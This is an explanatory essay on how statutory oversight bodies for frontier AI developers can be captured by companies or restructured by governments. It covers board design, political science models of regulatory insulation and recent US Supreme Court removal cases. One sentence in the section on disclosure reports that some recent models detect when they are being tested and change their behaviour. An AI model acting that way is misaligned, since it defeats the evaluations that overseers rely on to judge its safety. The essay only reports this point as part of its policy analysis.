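# Statutory oversight bodies for frontier AI: can fixed rules protect them from capture and restructuring?

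## What oversight bodies are and how they are captured or restructured

An oversight body is a public organisation that checks whether companies in a particular field follow the rules and keep risks within limits. Governments run such bodies for banks, nuclear plants and medicines. Legislatures are now deciding what kind of body should oversee frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Laws identify these companies by computing power, revenue or spending. Lawmakers can leave the make-up of the body to ministers, or they can write its size, membership and procedure into the law. The question is whether fixing these details in law protects the body later, when a government wants to change it or a dominant developer wants it to be lenient.

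The federal AI testing centre in the United States, for example, has no statute establishing it. It began in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, inside NIST, the Commerce Department's standards agency. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that he would turn it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), to serve as "industry's primary point of contact" in government (US Department of Commerce, *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, 2025). By the autumn of 2026 it had been renamed again, as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Congress voted on neither change, and a bill to put the centre into law cleared a House committee only in June 2026 (Roll Call, *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*, 2026).

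### The parts of an oversight body

A legislature creates a statutory body and gives it powers by passing a law. Other bodies exist by executive decision, such as a minister's order, which the next minister can withdraw. Some legal systems also let lawmakers entrench a rule, which means making it harder to change than an ordinary law, by placing it in a constitution or requiring a two-thirds vote to alter it.

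Some oversight bodies have a single head, but many have a board or commission. For these, the law usually fixes the number of members (a size rule) and restricts who may sit (a composition rule). A composition rule might require certain expertise, limit how many members come from one party, or bar people with ties to the industry. Each member is appointed for a term, in the United States typically by the president with the Senate's consent. Staggered terms end in different years, so a government cannot replace every member at once just by waiting. For-cause removal protection means that members can be dismissed before their terms end only for stated reasons, such as neglect or misconduct.

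The quorum is the minimum number of members who must be in office or present for the body to act, and the voting rule sets how many of them must agree. A hypothetical commission might have five members on five-year terms, with one term ending each year, a quorum of three, and decisions by a majority of those present. If nobody leaves early, a new government with no allies on the commission has to wait for three terms to end before its own appointees form a majority. At a meeting of three, two members can carry a decision. If three seats are empty, the remaining two members cannot decide anything.

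An oversight body also needs money, staff and information. Its money may come from the legislature's yearly budget, a levy on the industry, or both. Staff do most of the work, so pay scales and hiring limits matter a good deal. Jay Obernolte, the congressman behind the bill on the US testing centre, called the bill's authorisation of $20 million a year insufficient for the centre's duties, according to Roll Call. The bill also caps the number of technical experts the centre may hire. For information, a body may have legal power to demand documents, interviews and tests, or it may depend on what companies agree to show it.

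This is why formal independence should be distinguished from actual independence. Formal independence is what the law provides, while actual independence shows in how governments and companies treat the body and how its members behave. A board with excellent removal protection but no staff has a lot of formal independence but may have little actual independence. An office with no statute may act independently for years because nobody in power cares to interfere.

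### How a government can change a body

Restructuring means any change to a body's seats, members, powers, funding, reporting line or existence that alters what it will decide. A government has several ways of doing it:

- Amend or repeal the law behind the body. This takes a vote in the legislature, which a government with a secure majority can usually win.
- Add seats or abolish them. Adding seats in order to change the majority is called packing.
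- Dismiss members, or the head. The White House removed a new director of the US testing centre four days into his job in April 2026, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*.
- Leave seats empty, until the body lacks a quorum or an acting head runs it indefinitely.
- Cut its funds, or hold them flat while its duties grow.
- Move its reporting line, so that its staff answer to someone else.
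- Merge it into another organisation, split it up, or abolish it.

If a government can count on *f* of a board's *n* members and packs the board with *k* loyal ones, it gains a majority when *f* + *k* is more than half of *n* + *k*, or *k* > *n* − 2*f*. With two allies on a board of five, it needs two new seats (four votes of seven). With one ally, it needs four (five votes of nine). It could instead gain a majority by abolishing the same number of opponents' seats. With two allies on a board of five, removing two of the three opponents leaves the allies in control of a board of three. These calculations assume full attendance and that members vote as the government expects, though appointees do not always vote that way.

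These routes differ in whose consent they require. Where a statute fixes the number of seats, a government needs the legislature to change it, but leaving a seat vacant usually needs nobody's consent. A reporting line can change by instruction, or by an informal request that leaves the organisation chart as it was. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reports that two former officials told the Associated Press that staff at the US testing centre had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

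### How a dominant company can gain influence

A company cannot appoint or dismiss a regulator, but it can lobby the people with that power for any of the changes just listed. That lobbying can seek a stronger body as well as a weaker one. For example, ABC News reported that OpenAI asked policymakers to give the US testing centre more money and support. Such a request may serve the public, the company, or both, and the request alone does not show which.

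A company can also capture an oversight body through the body's daily work, without any change to its legal form. A regulator that cannot test a product itself relies on the company's account of it, and the company chooses what to measure and how to present the results. The company may lend staff to the regulator, or may have previously employed most of the qualified recruits. Even without any bargain, officials who deal with the same company every week may come to share its outlook, which scholars call cultural capture.

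Funding is another route to capture, though the risk varies greatly with the arrangement. Financial regulators commonly depend on fees from the firms they oversee. If the law sets the fee and every firm must pay, a displeased company cannot simply stop paying, whereas a voluntary donor can threaten to withdraw its money. Self-regulatory organisations have even closer ties to industry, because they are private bodies, usually funded by the industry itself, that make and enforce its rules under a public agency's supervision. FINRA does this for American stockbrokers under the Securities and Exchange Commission.

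A company may also choose its own assessor. Several proposals for AI rely on an independent verification organisation (IVO), a private assessor that a government licenses or designates to check how a developer manages risk. If each developer picks and pays its own IVO, an IVO known for being strict may attract few clients. The government could counteract this through licensing if the licensing office checks the quality of assessments and is willing to withdraw licences.

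The last route to capture is the prospect of a later job. An official who hopes to work for a company in two years has a reason to stay on good terms with it now. This influence is hard to document because the company never has to mention a job. A size rule does not address it, but cooling-off periods, which bar former officials from such jobs for some years, do so directly.

### What capture is, and why it is hard to recognise

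A regulator is captured when it consistently serves the interests of those it regulates, or of another narrow group, instead of the public purpose in its law. A single bad decision is not enough. A regulator that a president has filled with friends, and that serves those friends' interests, is captured even if the industry hates it.

The public interest is hard to define, so Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist at Harvard, suggests in ProMarket that observers infer it from statutes that Congress has passed, the president has signed and the courts have upheld if challenged. This gives observers a standard for identifying capture, which then means that special interests have shifted policy away from the statute's purpose. Carpenter says capture can range from weak to strong.

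Carpenter and the historian David Moss have proposed a more demanding definition, quoted in the New Rambler Review's *What Is Regulatory Capture?*, which requires that regulation turn towards the industry "by the intent and action of the industry itself". By this definition, a regulator that goes easy on companies out of laziness, or because it shares their worldview, is not captured, even if the companies benefit. Proving capture in this sense requires evidence of something the industry did.

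Reading the public interest from statutes also has a weakness. Carpenter and Moss's definition covers regulation "in law or application", but a regulator passes the statutory test if it faithfully applies a law that a company shaped before the regulator existed. A body without a statute is even harder to judge because there is no fixed text to compare its conduct with, and if a minister rewrites its purpose, staff who carry out the new purpose are doing their job.

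Carpenter and Moss (2014) argue in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* that observers find capture too easily, even with an agreed definition, and call it "very commonly misdiagnosed". They mention a telecommunications commissioner who cast pivotal votes in a series of industry-friendly decisions and, just over a year later, left for a senior post at a regulated company. They grant that capture is plausible here but argue that this isn't proof, just as a quarrel between a father and son days before the father's murder would make the son a suspect but would not be enough to convict him.

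Their treatment of a famous old letter is instructive. In 1892 Richard Olney, a corporate attorney who soon became attorney general, advised a railroad president not to seek the repeal of the law behind the Interstate Commerce Commission. The Commission satisfied the public's demand for supervision, he wrote, while the supervision was almost entirely nominal, and with age it would lean further towards the railroads' view. Writers have quoted this ever since as proof that the first national regulators were captives. Carpenter and Moss point out that it records one interested man's prediction. It contains no evidence of what the Commission went on to do. (It does show why a company might prefer a tame regulator to none.)

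Statistics and patterns of behaviour can mislead in the same way. The economist W. Kip Viscusi noticed that large textile firms stopped asking for changes to the US limits on cotton dust once they had met them, and he inferred that the firms valued the rule as a barrier to newcomers. He may be right, but Carpenter and Moss (2014) reply in *Detecting and Measuring Capture* that a rule may also survive through inertia, because American institutions make any change difficult, or because the public likes it. They write that several generations of research offer partial correlations rather than demonstrations of capture.

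A regulator that sides with a developer may be captured, or it may honestly agree. Suppose a developer tells a regulator that a new model cannot help anyone build a weapon, and the regulator clears it. If the regulator ran its own tests, or outside experts without ties to the developer reached the same view, honest agreement is the better explanation. If the regulator's staff recommended against clearance and their superiors overruled them after meeting with the company, capture becomes more likely. Other signs of capture include company drafts that reappear word for word in the final rule, job offers during a pending case, and more lenient treatment of one company than of a rival on similar facts, but any one of these signs proves little. Showing capture requires a run of decisions in one direction, a gap between those decisions and the law's purpose, and some evidence of influence.

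Legitimate reform raises a similar problem on the government's side, because people who want a stronger testing centre and people who want a more obedient one may both ask to change whom it reports to. When the administration planned to move three senior officials of the US testing centre to the White House in October 2026, a White House official cited coordination problems with the Commerce Department, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). ABC News reported that critics feared politics would influence the centre's findings, while others thought closeness to the president might bring it prominence and money. Some members of Congress have considered moving the centre to another department because the Commerce Department's mission of economic growth may conflict with safety, according to Transformer.

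The motives for changing an oversight body are hard to judge, but it helps to check whether the stated problem existed before the change and whether the change addresses it. Timing also matters. A new majority that arrives a week before an awkward ruling suggests a different motive from one that takes office after the next election. The most useful evidence comes later, from comparing the body's decisions on similar cases before and after the change, including what it publishes and withholds.

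### What is particular to frontier AI

Much of this applies to any regulated industry, but frontier AI has unusually few companies. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) puts the number in the United States at five to ten. Having so few companies helps a regulator get to know each one well, but it also means that officials deal with the same people repeatedly and that those companies are the obvious employers for officials who leave. Capture is also harder to detect, because a pattern of favour only becomes clear over many decisions, and a body that assesses a handful of major models a year will make few.

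The companies also hold much of the expertise. Ball and Ramakrishnan say the government has a "dearth of technical expertise" in AI. Paul Christiano, the head of AI safety at the US testing centre, used to lead work on alignment (making AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend) at OpenAI, according to Transformer. People like him can tell when a company's tests are poor. A composition rule that excluded everyone who had worked in the industry would exclude them along with the people it is meant to stop. Lawmakers have to decide how long ago an industry job must have ended, and whether shares in a former employer should disqualify someone.

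In May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that let it test models before release. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, and developers had often given it versions with reduced or no safeguards, which an outsider could not otherwise examine. But the agreements are voluntary, so a developer that dislikes the findings can decline to renew, and CAISI therefore has a reason to be careful with its criticism.

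A legal power to demand access would remove that dependence, and Peter Wills argues for such powers in *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers*. Under regulatory supervision, as he describes it, officials can gather information from a company and have wide discretion over how to use it, sometimes with limited accountability. He would allow this only where no other approach would work, and thinks frontier AI is such a case. Discretion lets officials respond to a fast-moving technology without waiting for a new rule, but it also gives a company more to gain from winning those officials over and a government more to gain from replacing them.

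## What theory says about rules that bind later governments

Lawmakers who give officials wide discretion usually want assurance that officials ten years later will use it for the same purpose. Political scientists and economists have modelled how lawmakers might get that assurance and who would have reason to undo it. Most of the models describe the United States, where a new law normally needs the consent of the House, the Senate and the president. Some of the conclusions fail in countries where one parliamentary majority can change any law.

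### Why lawmakers cannot simply correct an agency later

McCubbins, Noll and Weingast (1989) argue in *Structure and Process, Politics and Policy* that a legislature without fixed rules cannot control an agency by watching it and passing a new law whenever it strays, even if lawmakers see everything the agency does and never change their minds.

Their diagrams use two policy dimensions, but one is enough to show the problem. Suppose the strictness of a testing rule is scored from 0 to 10, and the House prefers 8, the Senate 6 and the president 3. Starting from no rule, they settle on 6, the most the president will accept. The agency then applies the rule at a strictness of 4. The House and Senate want to restore 6, but the president prefers 4 and vetoes the correction, and the model leaves out veto overrides. If the agency moves to any other point between 3 and 8, either the House or the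 president likes the result better than 6 and can block a return. If the agency goes as far as 1, all three want a stricter rule, but they still can't restore 6, because it is further from the president's 3 than 1 is. He will accept nothing above 5.

McCubbins and colleagues use air pollution as their example. Federal courts read the Clean Air Amendments of 1970 as requiring the government to prevent significant deterioration of air quality, and McCubbins and colleagues argue that the coalition behind the law could not restore its original policy. They read the more demanding rulemaking procedure that Congress gave the Environmental Protection Agency in 1977 as protection against further shocks. Their model covers a single round, and they acknowledge that repeated dealings between the same people can produce more complicated results.

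So lawmakers have reason to constrain an agency in advance. If they know what outcome they want, they can write it into the law. On a technical subject where knowledge keeps changing, they often don't know, and can only fix who takes part in decisions and on what terms. One of those terms is the burden of proof. The authors contrast drugs, which a company had to prove safe before selling, with chemicals, which the government had to prove dangerous before banning. Another is funding, since an agency that can pay for its own studies depends less on the information that well-organised interests choose to supply.

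Procedure also causes delay, which is useful in this theory. An agency that must announce a change, take comments, hold a hearing and publish its reasons cannot surprise anyone, so the groups behind the original law have time to object before the new policy gains supporters of its own.

McCubbins and colleagues call this stacking the deck. They expect an agency designed this way to run on a kind of autopilot, adjusting its policies as the wishes of its favoured groups change. This is a concern for anyone relying on procedure to protect the public, because if frontier developers help to write an oversight law, its procedures may preserve what the developers gained from the bargain as effectively as what anyone else gained.

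It is also doubtful that procedures designed to favour a law's intended beneficiaries will keep favouring them. *Administrative Procedures and Political Control of the Bureaucracy* tested this idea on a reform of how Medicare, the American health programme for older people, pays doctors. During public consultation, the responsible agency responded more to doctors who expected fee cuts than to the reform's intended beneficiaries. The study covers one procedure in one reform, and Congress may have influenced the agency by other means, but it suggests that a right to comment can end up helping those with the most to lose.

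According to a footnote in the 1989 article, a president can dismiss agency heads and issue executive orders without the agreement of either chamber, so he can shift an agency's policy towards his own preferences while Congress is deadlocked. This matters for AI oversight because procedural rules constrain an agency but do much less to constrain a president who can replace the people running it.

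### Who has most reason to tie later hands

The political scientist Terry Moe brought elections into the argument in *The Politics of Bureaucratic Structure* (1989) and related essays. He starts from the fact that a group that controls an agency today does not own it, and its opponents may take control after the next election. De Figueiredo's *Electoral Competition, Political Uncertainty and Policy Insulation* (2001) lists the defences Moe expects from a group in its brief period of power: a detailed mandate, professional staff who will guard their autonomy, little political oversight, placement in a friendly part of government, and a larger role for the courts. Each defence also constrains the group itself, so Moe expects agency structures that their own creators would never choose on technical grounds.

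Opponents make an agency's design worse by trading their votes on the bill for changes to it. One of Moe's examples is OSHA, the American workplace safety agency. According to the student notes in Wikisum's *Moe*, the labour movement was unsure of its future influence and burdened OSHA with "awkward agency-forcing mechanisms". Business won structural concessions that Moe thinks crippled the agency.

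These defences last only if repeal is hard. In Moe's account, American law is hard to change because so many people can block a new statute. In a parliamentary system, a government with a majority can repeal these defences, since one legislature generally cannot bind the next.

De Figueiredo modelled Moe's argument as a game and reached a different conclusion. Two groups compete for power over an endless series of rounds. The winner of each round enacts its own programme and chooses whether to overturn its rival's. If only one programme stands, its owner gets 1 and the rival gets 0. If both stand, each group gets β, which is between 0 and 1. Both groups discount the next round by a factor δ. They tolerate each other's programmes until one group overturns the other's, and from then on each overturns whatever it can.

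For the group in power, lasting tolerance is worth β/(1 − δ), and overturning is worth 1 + δp/(1 − δ), where p is the group's chance of winning any later round. The stronger group gains more from overturning, so tolerance holds only if β ≥ 1 − δw, where w is the weaker group's chance of winning. With δ at 0.9, evenly matched groups tolerate each other if β is at least 0.55. If the weaker group wins only one round in five, β has to be at least 0.82. Tolerance is therefore easiest to sustain between evenly matched groups, because each can expect the other to return to power soon.

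De Figueiredo uses American tariffs as an illustration. Of the thirty Congresses between 1871 and 1931, Republicans controlled both chambers in eighteen and Democrats in five. Neither party had much reason to compromise, and tariffs generally rose under Republicans and fell under Democrats. In 1934 the Democrats, who had usually lost, passed a law that moved control over tariffs from Congress to the president. De Figueiredo reads this as an attempt to make their cuts last.

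In a second version of the game, a group can make its programme permanent when it first takes power, but doing so reduces the programme's value from 1 to α. Suppose that δ is 0.9 and β is 0.6, that the rival does not protect its programme, and that both groups overturn whatever they can. A group that wins one round in five then gains from permanence even if the programme loses about 60 per cent of its value. A group that wins four rounds in five will accept a loss of at most about 12 per cent. In the published article, de Figueiredo (2002) concludes that in systems with many veto points only electorally weak groups will insulate their policies, and that the conditions for doing so are rare.

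De Figueiredo and Moe disagree partly over what "uncertainty" means. De Figueiredo calls an election most uncertain when the odds are even, and he concedes that if uncertainty means a group's own risk of losing, his results support Moe's intuition. But groups that alternate in power, with no uncertainty at all, find tolerance slightly easier still, so regular turnover seems to matter more than not knowing who will win.

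His other case is early radio. Broadcasters wanted federal regulation in the 1920s, faced almost no organised opposition and expected none. Congress gave the Federal Radio Commission wide discretion under a vague duty to serve the public interest, with few procedural protections. If the same logic applies to AI, a dominant developer that expects to keep its influence should be comfortable with a flexible body with a broad mandate. Groups that get a rare chance to shape legislation, perhaps after an accident, should demand rigid statutes and be willing to accept a clumsy agency in return. This prediction rests on two games and a few illustrations, and a developer might equally want fixed rules because they make planning easier.

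### What changes when one company holds most of the stake

In all of this, the danger comes from the next government or from a disobedient agency. Models of capture start from the regulated company.

George Stigler's *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) treats regulation as something an industry can acquire. The state can compel people, so it can give an industry subsidies, barriers against newcomers, curbs on substitute products or fixed prices. Politicians need votes and money. Each voter loses too little from such favours to make studying the subject worthwhile, while the companies stand to gain a great deal. Stigler concluded that industries, as a rule, get the regulation they want and that it works mainly for their benefit. He assumes that everyone follows self-interest, and he gives the agency little independent role, since it follows the politicians once an industry has won them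 over.

Companies also have trouble acting together, but less so when a few of them dominate the industry. Suppose lenient testing would save the AI industry $100 million, and the campaign to get it would cost $15 million. With ten equal developers, each would save $10 million, so none would fund the campaign alone and each would hope the others paid. If one developer stood to get 60 per cent of the savings, it could pay for the whole campaign and still come out $45 million ahead.

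Concentration helps the dominant company, but it also creates a check on favouritism. In an industry of five to ten developers, a rival that loses from favouritism has a large stake of its own and the expertise to notice. This check works when a regulator favours one developer over another, but it probably fails when the favour suits all the established companies, as a barrier to new entrants would.

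*The Politics of Government Decision-Making* (Laffont and Tirole, 1991) models a legislature, an agency and a regulated company that knows its own costs. The agency sometimes finds evidence about those costs, and it can hide this evidence but cannot forge it. If it hides evidence that the company's costs are low, the company keeps a profit R that the legislature would otherwise have taken away. The company can spend up to R on rewarding officials, with money or later jobs, though part of the value is usually lost. If officials receive a fraction k of what the company spends, the legislature must offer them at least kR for honest reports, or the company can outbid it.

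For a frontier developer, R could be enormous. If hiding a test result saves the company $200 million and k is one half, honesty would have to be worth $100 million to the officials concerned, and no government pays that much. Laffont and Tirole's other remedy is to shrink R by making the company's gains depend less on what the agency reports. For AI, this could mean requiring certain precautions for every model above a threshold, whatever the agency finds. Companies would then gain less from hiding a result, but developers of safe models would have to take unnecessary precautions.

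The model also assumes that the agency can learn the truth. *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (Hadfield, 2026) argues that governments know little about how frontier models work beyond what companies choose to disclose. It proposes compulsory registration, under which developers would confidentially report a model's size, training data, test results and known risks. Developers could not withhold this evidence from officials by declining to renew an agreement.

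Disclosure may not be enough, though. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, compares six AI governance arrangements and argues that oversight requires an overseer who can evaluate the system independently. Some recent models detect when they are being tested and change their behaviour, so even full access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) may leave officials unsure. He also finds that the quality of a body's design matters more for its resilience than for its legitimacy. The ratings behind the comparison come from one analyst, and Rost offers the patterns as hypotheses.

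Board size gives little protection against this kind of influence. If all the members rely on the same test report, a company that shapes the report influences all of them. A larger board helps more when a company has to win over members one at a time, because it then needs a majority, which is three members on a full board of five and five on a full board of nine.

### A five-member board under pressure

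In de Figueiredo's second game, protection is permanent once a group has given something up to get it, and he says protection for a limited number of rounds leads to similar results. A real board can be much easier to change. For example, the five-member commission described earlier has one term ending each year and a quorum of three. Suppose a hostile government takes office and, for simplicity, fills each vacancy immediately with a loyal member.

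If the government has no allies on the board, it has to wait until the third expiry, between two and three years after taking office, to gain a majority without adding seats. To gain one on its first day, it would need six new seats, giving it six votes of eleven. It would need four new seats after the first expiry and two after the second. Staggered terms and a fixed number of seats therefore support each other, since the government must add more seats the less time it waits.

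If the government can dismiss members at will, it can take control of the board without waiting for terms to end or adding seats. It removes three opponents and appoints three allies. If it only wants to stop the board from acting, it succeeds even when the Senate delays the replacements, because the two remaining members fall short of the quorum.

Suppose the statute also says that no party may hold more than three seats. The government's party has three members and its opponents have two. The government dismisses the two opponents without replacing them. The remaining three members still meet the quorum, and they comply with the cap because it limits how many seats one party may hold but doesn't require other parties to hold any.

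A higher quorum would stop this, but it would also make the board easier to paralyse:

| Quorum on a board of five | Departures that stop the board | Votes that carry a decision at the smallest valid meeting | Can three members of one party act alone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 2 | Yes |
| 3 | 3 | 2 | Yes |
| 4 | 2 | 3 | No |
| 5 | 1 | 3 | No |

No row protects the board against both dangers. A low quorum keeps the board working but lets a few remaining members act for it, and a company would need to win over fewer members to carry a vote at a thinly attended meeting. With a quorum of four, a government can shut the board down by dismissing two members. Allowing removal only for cause protects the board more than any choice of quorum, as long as the courts enforce it. Even then, a government can leave a seat empty when a term ends. A rule that members stay on until their successors arrive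 would prevent that, but it would also let a government keep a member it likes past the end of the term.

The party cap helps against packing. If a board grows to seven seats and the cap stays at three, the government's party cannot fill a majority. But the statute that adds the seats can also raise the cap, and a president can often find a sympathetic independent to appoint.

### The cheapest route left open

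The example suggests that a board is only as well protected as the easiest way to gain control of it. Suppose control of the board is worth 5 units of political effort to a government. Dismissing members takes 1 unit, cutting the budget takes 3, waiting for terms to end takes 4, and adding seats takes 7. A law that forbids new seats then changes nothing, because no sensible government would have added them. A ban on dismissal raises the minimum effort from 1 to 3, which is still worthwhile for the government. Securing the budget as well raises it to 4. The government gives up only when every remaining option takes more than 5.

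This argument is a useful warning against relying on one strong protection, but it understates the value of partial protection. A slower route to control leaves the government less time in control. Take a president with a four-year term and no allies on the board. If he can dismiss members at will, he controls the board for nearly all four years. If he has to wait for the third expiry, he controls it for between one and two. Closing the dismissal route therefore removes at least half of his time in control, even though he eventually gets his majority. During his first two years, the board can still make decisions that are awkward for him because he has not yet captured it.

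Publicity also matters. McCubbins and colleagues describe "fire alarm" oversight, in which the people a policy is supposed to benefit notice a problem and alert politicians. A bill to add seats to the board triggers this response, but an unfilled vacancy or an informal request about whom the staff report to may not. This is a reason to block the less visible ways of changing the board first, even where a more visible one would take fewer votes. A deadline for nominations, or a duty to publish every instruction to the board, would make such changes visible. Whether anyone responds depends on the audience, and a government whose supporters dislike the board may welcome the attention.

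A government that wants an oversight board to do nothing needs only vacancies, but one that wants favourable decisions needs a majority, because an empty board cannot approve a developer's model or issue a friendly rule. Whether paralysis helps a developer depends on what the law allows when the board does not act. The developer benefits if it may release a model unless the board objects. If it needs the board's approval first, paralysis blocks the release, which gives the largest company in the field a reason to lobby for a working board.

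Closing only some routes to political interference is risky, because a government that cannot dismiss a board's members may instead abolish the board or cut its funds. That could leave the public worse off than a few partisan appointments would have. How often governments switch in this way is a factual question that cannot be answered with the models.

### The price of durability

All of these protections also obstruct people who want to repair the board. If a developer has captured all five members, a reforming government must wait as long as a hostile one for three members' terms to expire, because the rule applies regardless of motive. Mistakes in the original law are hard to correct for the same reason. The legislature might have required expertise in testing methods that soon go out of date, or capped the number of technical staff at a figure that made sense for a handful of models.

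One response is to set a date by which someone must review the board and report to the legislature. This takes little effort and does little harm, but it changes nothing by itself. The review gives both reformers and anyone who wants to weaken the board an opportunity to act.

An expiry clause is stronger, because the law lapses unless the legislature renews it. Permanent American statutes are durable because the House, the Senate and the president can each block a repeal. Under an expiry clause, each can block the renewal instead, so a developer that wants the board gone needs to persuade only one of them. In the earlier example of a testing rule with a strictness of 6, a new president who prefers 1 could refuse to sign any renewal above 2 if the rule would otherwise lapse to 0. Expiry therefore suits particular powers or technical requirements better than the board itself, and it is safer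 if an earlier rule takes effect when the current one expires.

For AI, the best reply is to fix the structure and leave the standards adjustable. Hadfield draws a related distinction between substantive rules about what AI may do and laws that set up the institutions and processes for making such rules. In 2023 she and two colleagues suggested a registration threshold just above GPT-4, then the largest model available, and expected it to change. If Congress had fixed it at that level, the register would probably now include many models well behind the frontier. A statute could instead fix how board members are chosen and what developers must disclose, and let the board update the threshold.

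However, adjustable standards create a new way to weaken oversight. A minister who controls the threshold can raise it until no developer qualifies, leaving the board with its seats, budget and title but nothing to supervise. The statute could let only the board change the threshold, require it to publish reasons for each change, and set a minimum scope, such as always covering the five developers that spend the most on training. These rules would limit a minister but do less against a company that had already captured the board.

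For that case, the statute needs a way to remove members early. It could require both a published finding of misconduct and a vote in the legislature. A reformer with good evidence might obtain both. A government with a disciplined majority and a compliant investigator could too, though it would have to do so in public.

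## Which protections the courts uphold

After the US Supreme Court's decision in *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), American courts will not enforce for-cause removal protection for most federal regulators. If Congress created a frontier AI commission with the usual powers to make rules, bring cases and impose penalties, the president could almost certainly dismiss its members without cause. Several weaker protections survive in the US. The European Union's top court, by contrast, has repeatedly ruled against governments that interfered with regulators, so the protection a legislature can promise depends heavily on its jurisdiction.

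### How federal regulators lost their protection

The US Constitution sets out how senior officials are appointed but, apart from impeachment, not how they can be removed. In *Myers v. United States* (1926), the Supreme Court held that the president could dismiss a postmaster without the Senate's consent, and it described his power over officials in sweeping terms. It narrowed that view in *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* (1935). President Roosevelt had dismissed William Humphrey, a member of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair competition and deceptive treatment of consumers, two years into a seven-year term. The statute allowed removal only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office", and Roosevelt's letter gave no such reason. Humphrey died soon afterwards, and his executor sued for the unpaid salary. The justices unanimously found for the estate,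 reasoning that the FTC mostly assisted Congress and the courts, with duties they called quasi-legislative and quasi-judicial, and so did not wield the president's own power.

Congress went on to create dozens of similar commissions. But the leading case for removal protection may have vindicated a regulator who was close to capture. In a separate opinion in the Supreme Court's 2026 case, Justice Neil Gorsuch recounts that Humphrey seems to have owed his post mainly to party loyalty, and perhaps also to his close ties to north-western timber interests, which an FTC investigation had embarrassed.

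The justices began to narrow the rule in *Free Enterprise Fund v. Public Company Accounting Oversight Board* (2010). The board supervises the auditors of listed companies. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) could dismiss the board's members only for cause, and the justices assumed that the president could dismiss SEC commissioners only for cause as well. They rejected this double layer of protection by five votes to four. In *Seila Law v. Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (2020), they also rejected protection for a single director who heads an agency. Both times they struck down the removal clause and left the agency running. A regulator that loses its protection therefore usually keeps its powers, and the president gains control of them.

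In January 2025 the FTC had three Democratic members and two Republicans. The Democratic chair resigned, as is customary, and in March President Trump dismissed the other two Democrats, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya. He alleged no misconduct and told them their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. That left only two Republicans, which the statute allowed because it bars any party from holding more than three seats. Slaughter sued and won in the lower courts, which considered themselves bound by *Humphrey's*. On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court overruled that precedent by six votes to three.

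Chief Justice John Roberts started from the constitutional text that vests "the executive Power" in one president. He reasoned that nobody can carry out every law alone, so officials act as the president's deputies, and the president can answer for them only if he can dismiss them. Roberts found support in the First Congress, which deleted a clause making the head of the new department of foreign affairs removable by the president in 1789, because the clause implied that Congress was granting a power he already had. The FTC makes binding rules, decides cases in-house and sues companies for penalties that can reach billions of dollars. Roberts treated all of this as executive power, however the justices had classified it in 1935.

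He also dismissed the objection that Congress had relied on *Humphrey's* for ninety years. He wrote that an agency beyond the president's control often becomes more subservient to Congress, so these bodies were never free of politics, and that voters know whom to blame if the president controls them.

Justice Sonia Sotomayor, joined by Elena Kagan and Ketanji Brown Jackson, answered that the Constitution's silence on removal leaves the matter to Congress and the president, who make laws together. In her reading, members of Congress debated in 1789 whether the president had any removal power without a grant from Congress, but never settled whether Congress could limit it. She also pointed to the Sinking Fund Commission of 1790, whose members included the chief justice and the vice president, neither of whom the president could dismiss from their main offices. Roberts replied that the president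 could still have excluded those two from the commission, and that the other members were cabinet secretaries. Both sides rely on thin historical evidence.

Sotomayor and Roberts disagree more deeply about who should weigh accountability against stability and impartiality. Sotomayor would leave that judgment to the elected branches. She noted that presidents could already choose the FTC's chair, influence its budget and remove members who neglected their duties. Her most important warning for anyone designing a new body was that party limits and fixed terms lose much of their force without removal protection, and that in the extreme a president could reduce a commission to its chair. Roberts's answer, so far as he gave one, was that voters can punish a president who governs badly.

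Gorsuch joined the majority but worried about the result. Congress had given these commissions broad powers to write rules and judge disputes, perhaps only because it thought presidents could not command them. Now presidents can, and Congress would need enough votes to override a veto to take the powers back. Gorsuch wrote that a business that survives one agency's investigation may then face a hostile rule from another and a prosecution from a third. A frontier developer out of favour with the White House would have reason to fear the same. A developer that can persuade the White House benefits, because it no longer has to persuade three of five commissioners. The law firm Gibson Dunn expects policy to become more volatile from one administration to the next (*Supreme Court Rules “Independent” Executive Agencies Unconstitutional*, 2026).

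The justices decided only the FTC's case, but the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) describes similar protections at dozens of agencies as on "precarious legal footing". Gillian Metzger, an administrative law scholar at Columbia, thinks the majority's language is so broad that it could give the president direct control over virtually all federal employees, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). The majority left in place older precedents that let Congress protect some lower-ranking officers and civil servants. Such staff would do most of the testing at an AI body, so its actual independence may depend more on how courts treat them than on what happens to its commissioners.

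### Why the Federal Reserve escaped

In August 2025 Trump announced that he was dismissing Lisa Cook, a governor of the Federal Reserve, America's central bank, over allegations of mortgage fraud from before she took office. No president had fired a governor in the bank's 111 years, according to the Supreme Court's *Trump v. Cook* (2026). The justices ruled five to four, on the same day they decided *Slaughter*, that he could not remove her while her lawsuit continued. Roberts again wrote for the majority, which also included Brett Kavanaugh and the three *Slaughter* dissenters.

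In *Trump v. Cook*, the Supreme Court held that courts may review whether the president had cause to remove a Federal Reserve governor, that he must give her notice and a chance to rebut the charges before removing her, and that a judge may keep her in office during the lawsuit. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026) adds that the Court set a "substantial threshold" for cause, which depends partly on how serious the misconduct is and how closely it relates to the job. The law firm Paul, Weiss quotes the majority as requiring "an unfitness for the place", not merely a wish for a more congenial replacement. But the Court declined to define cause fully, and a former Treasury official told Semafor that it remains to be seen how Trump would fare if he tried again.

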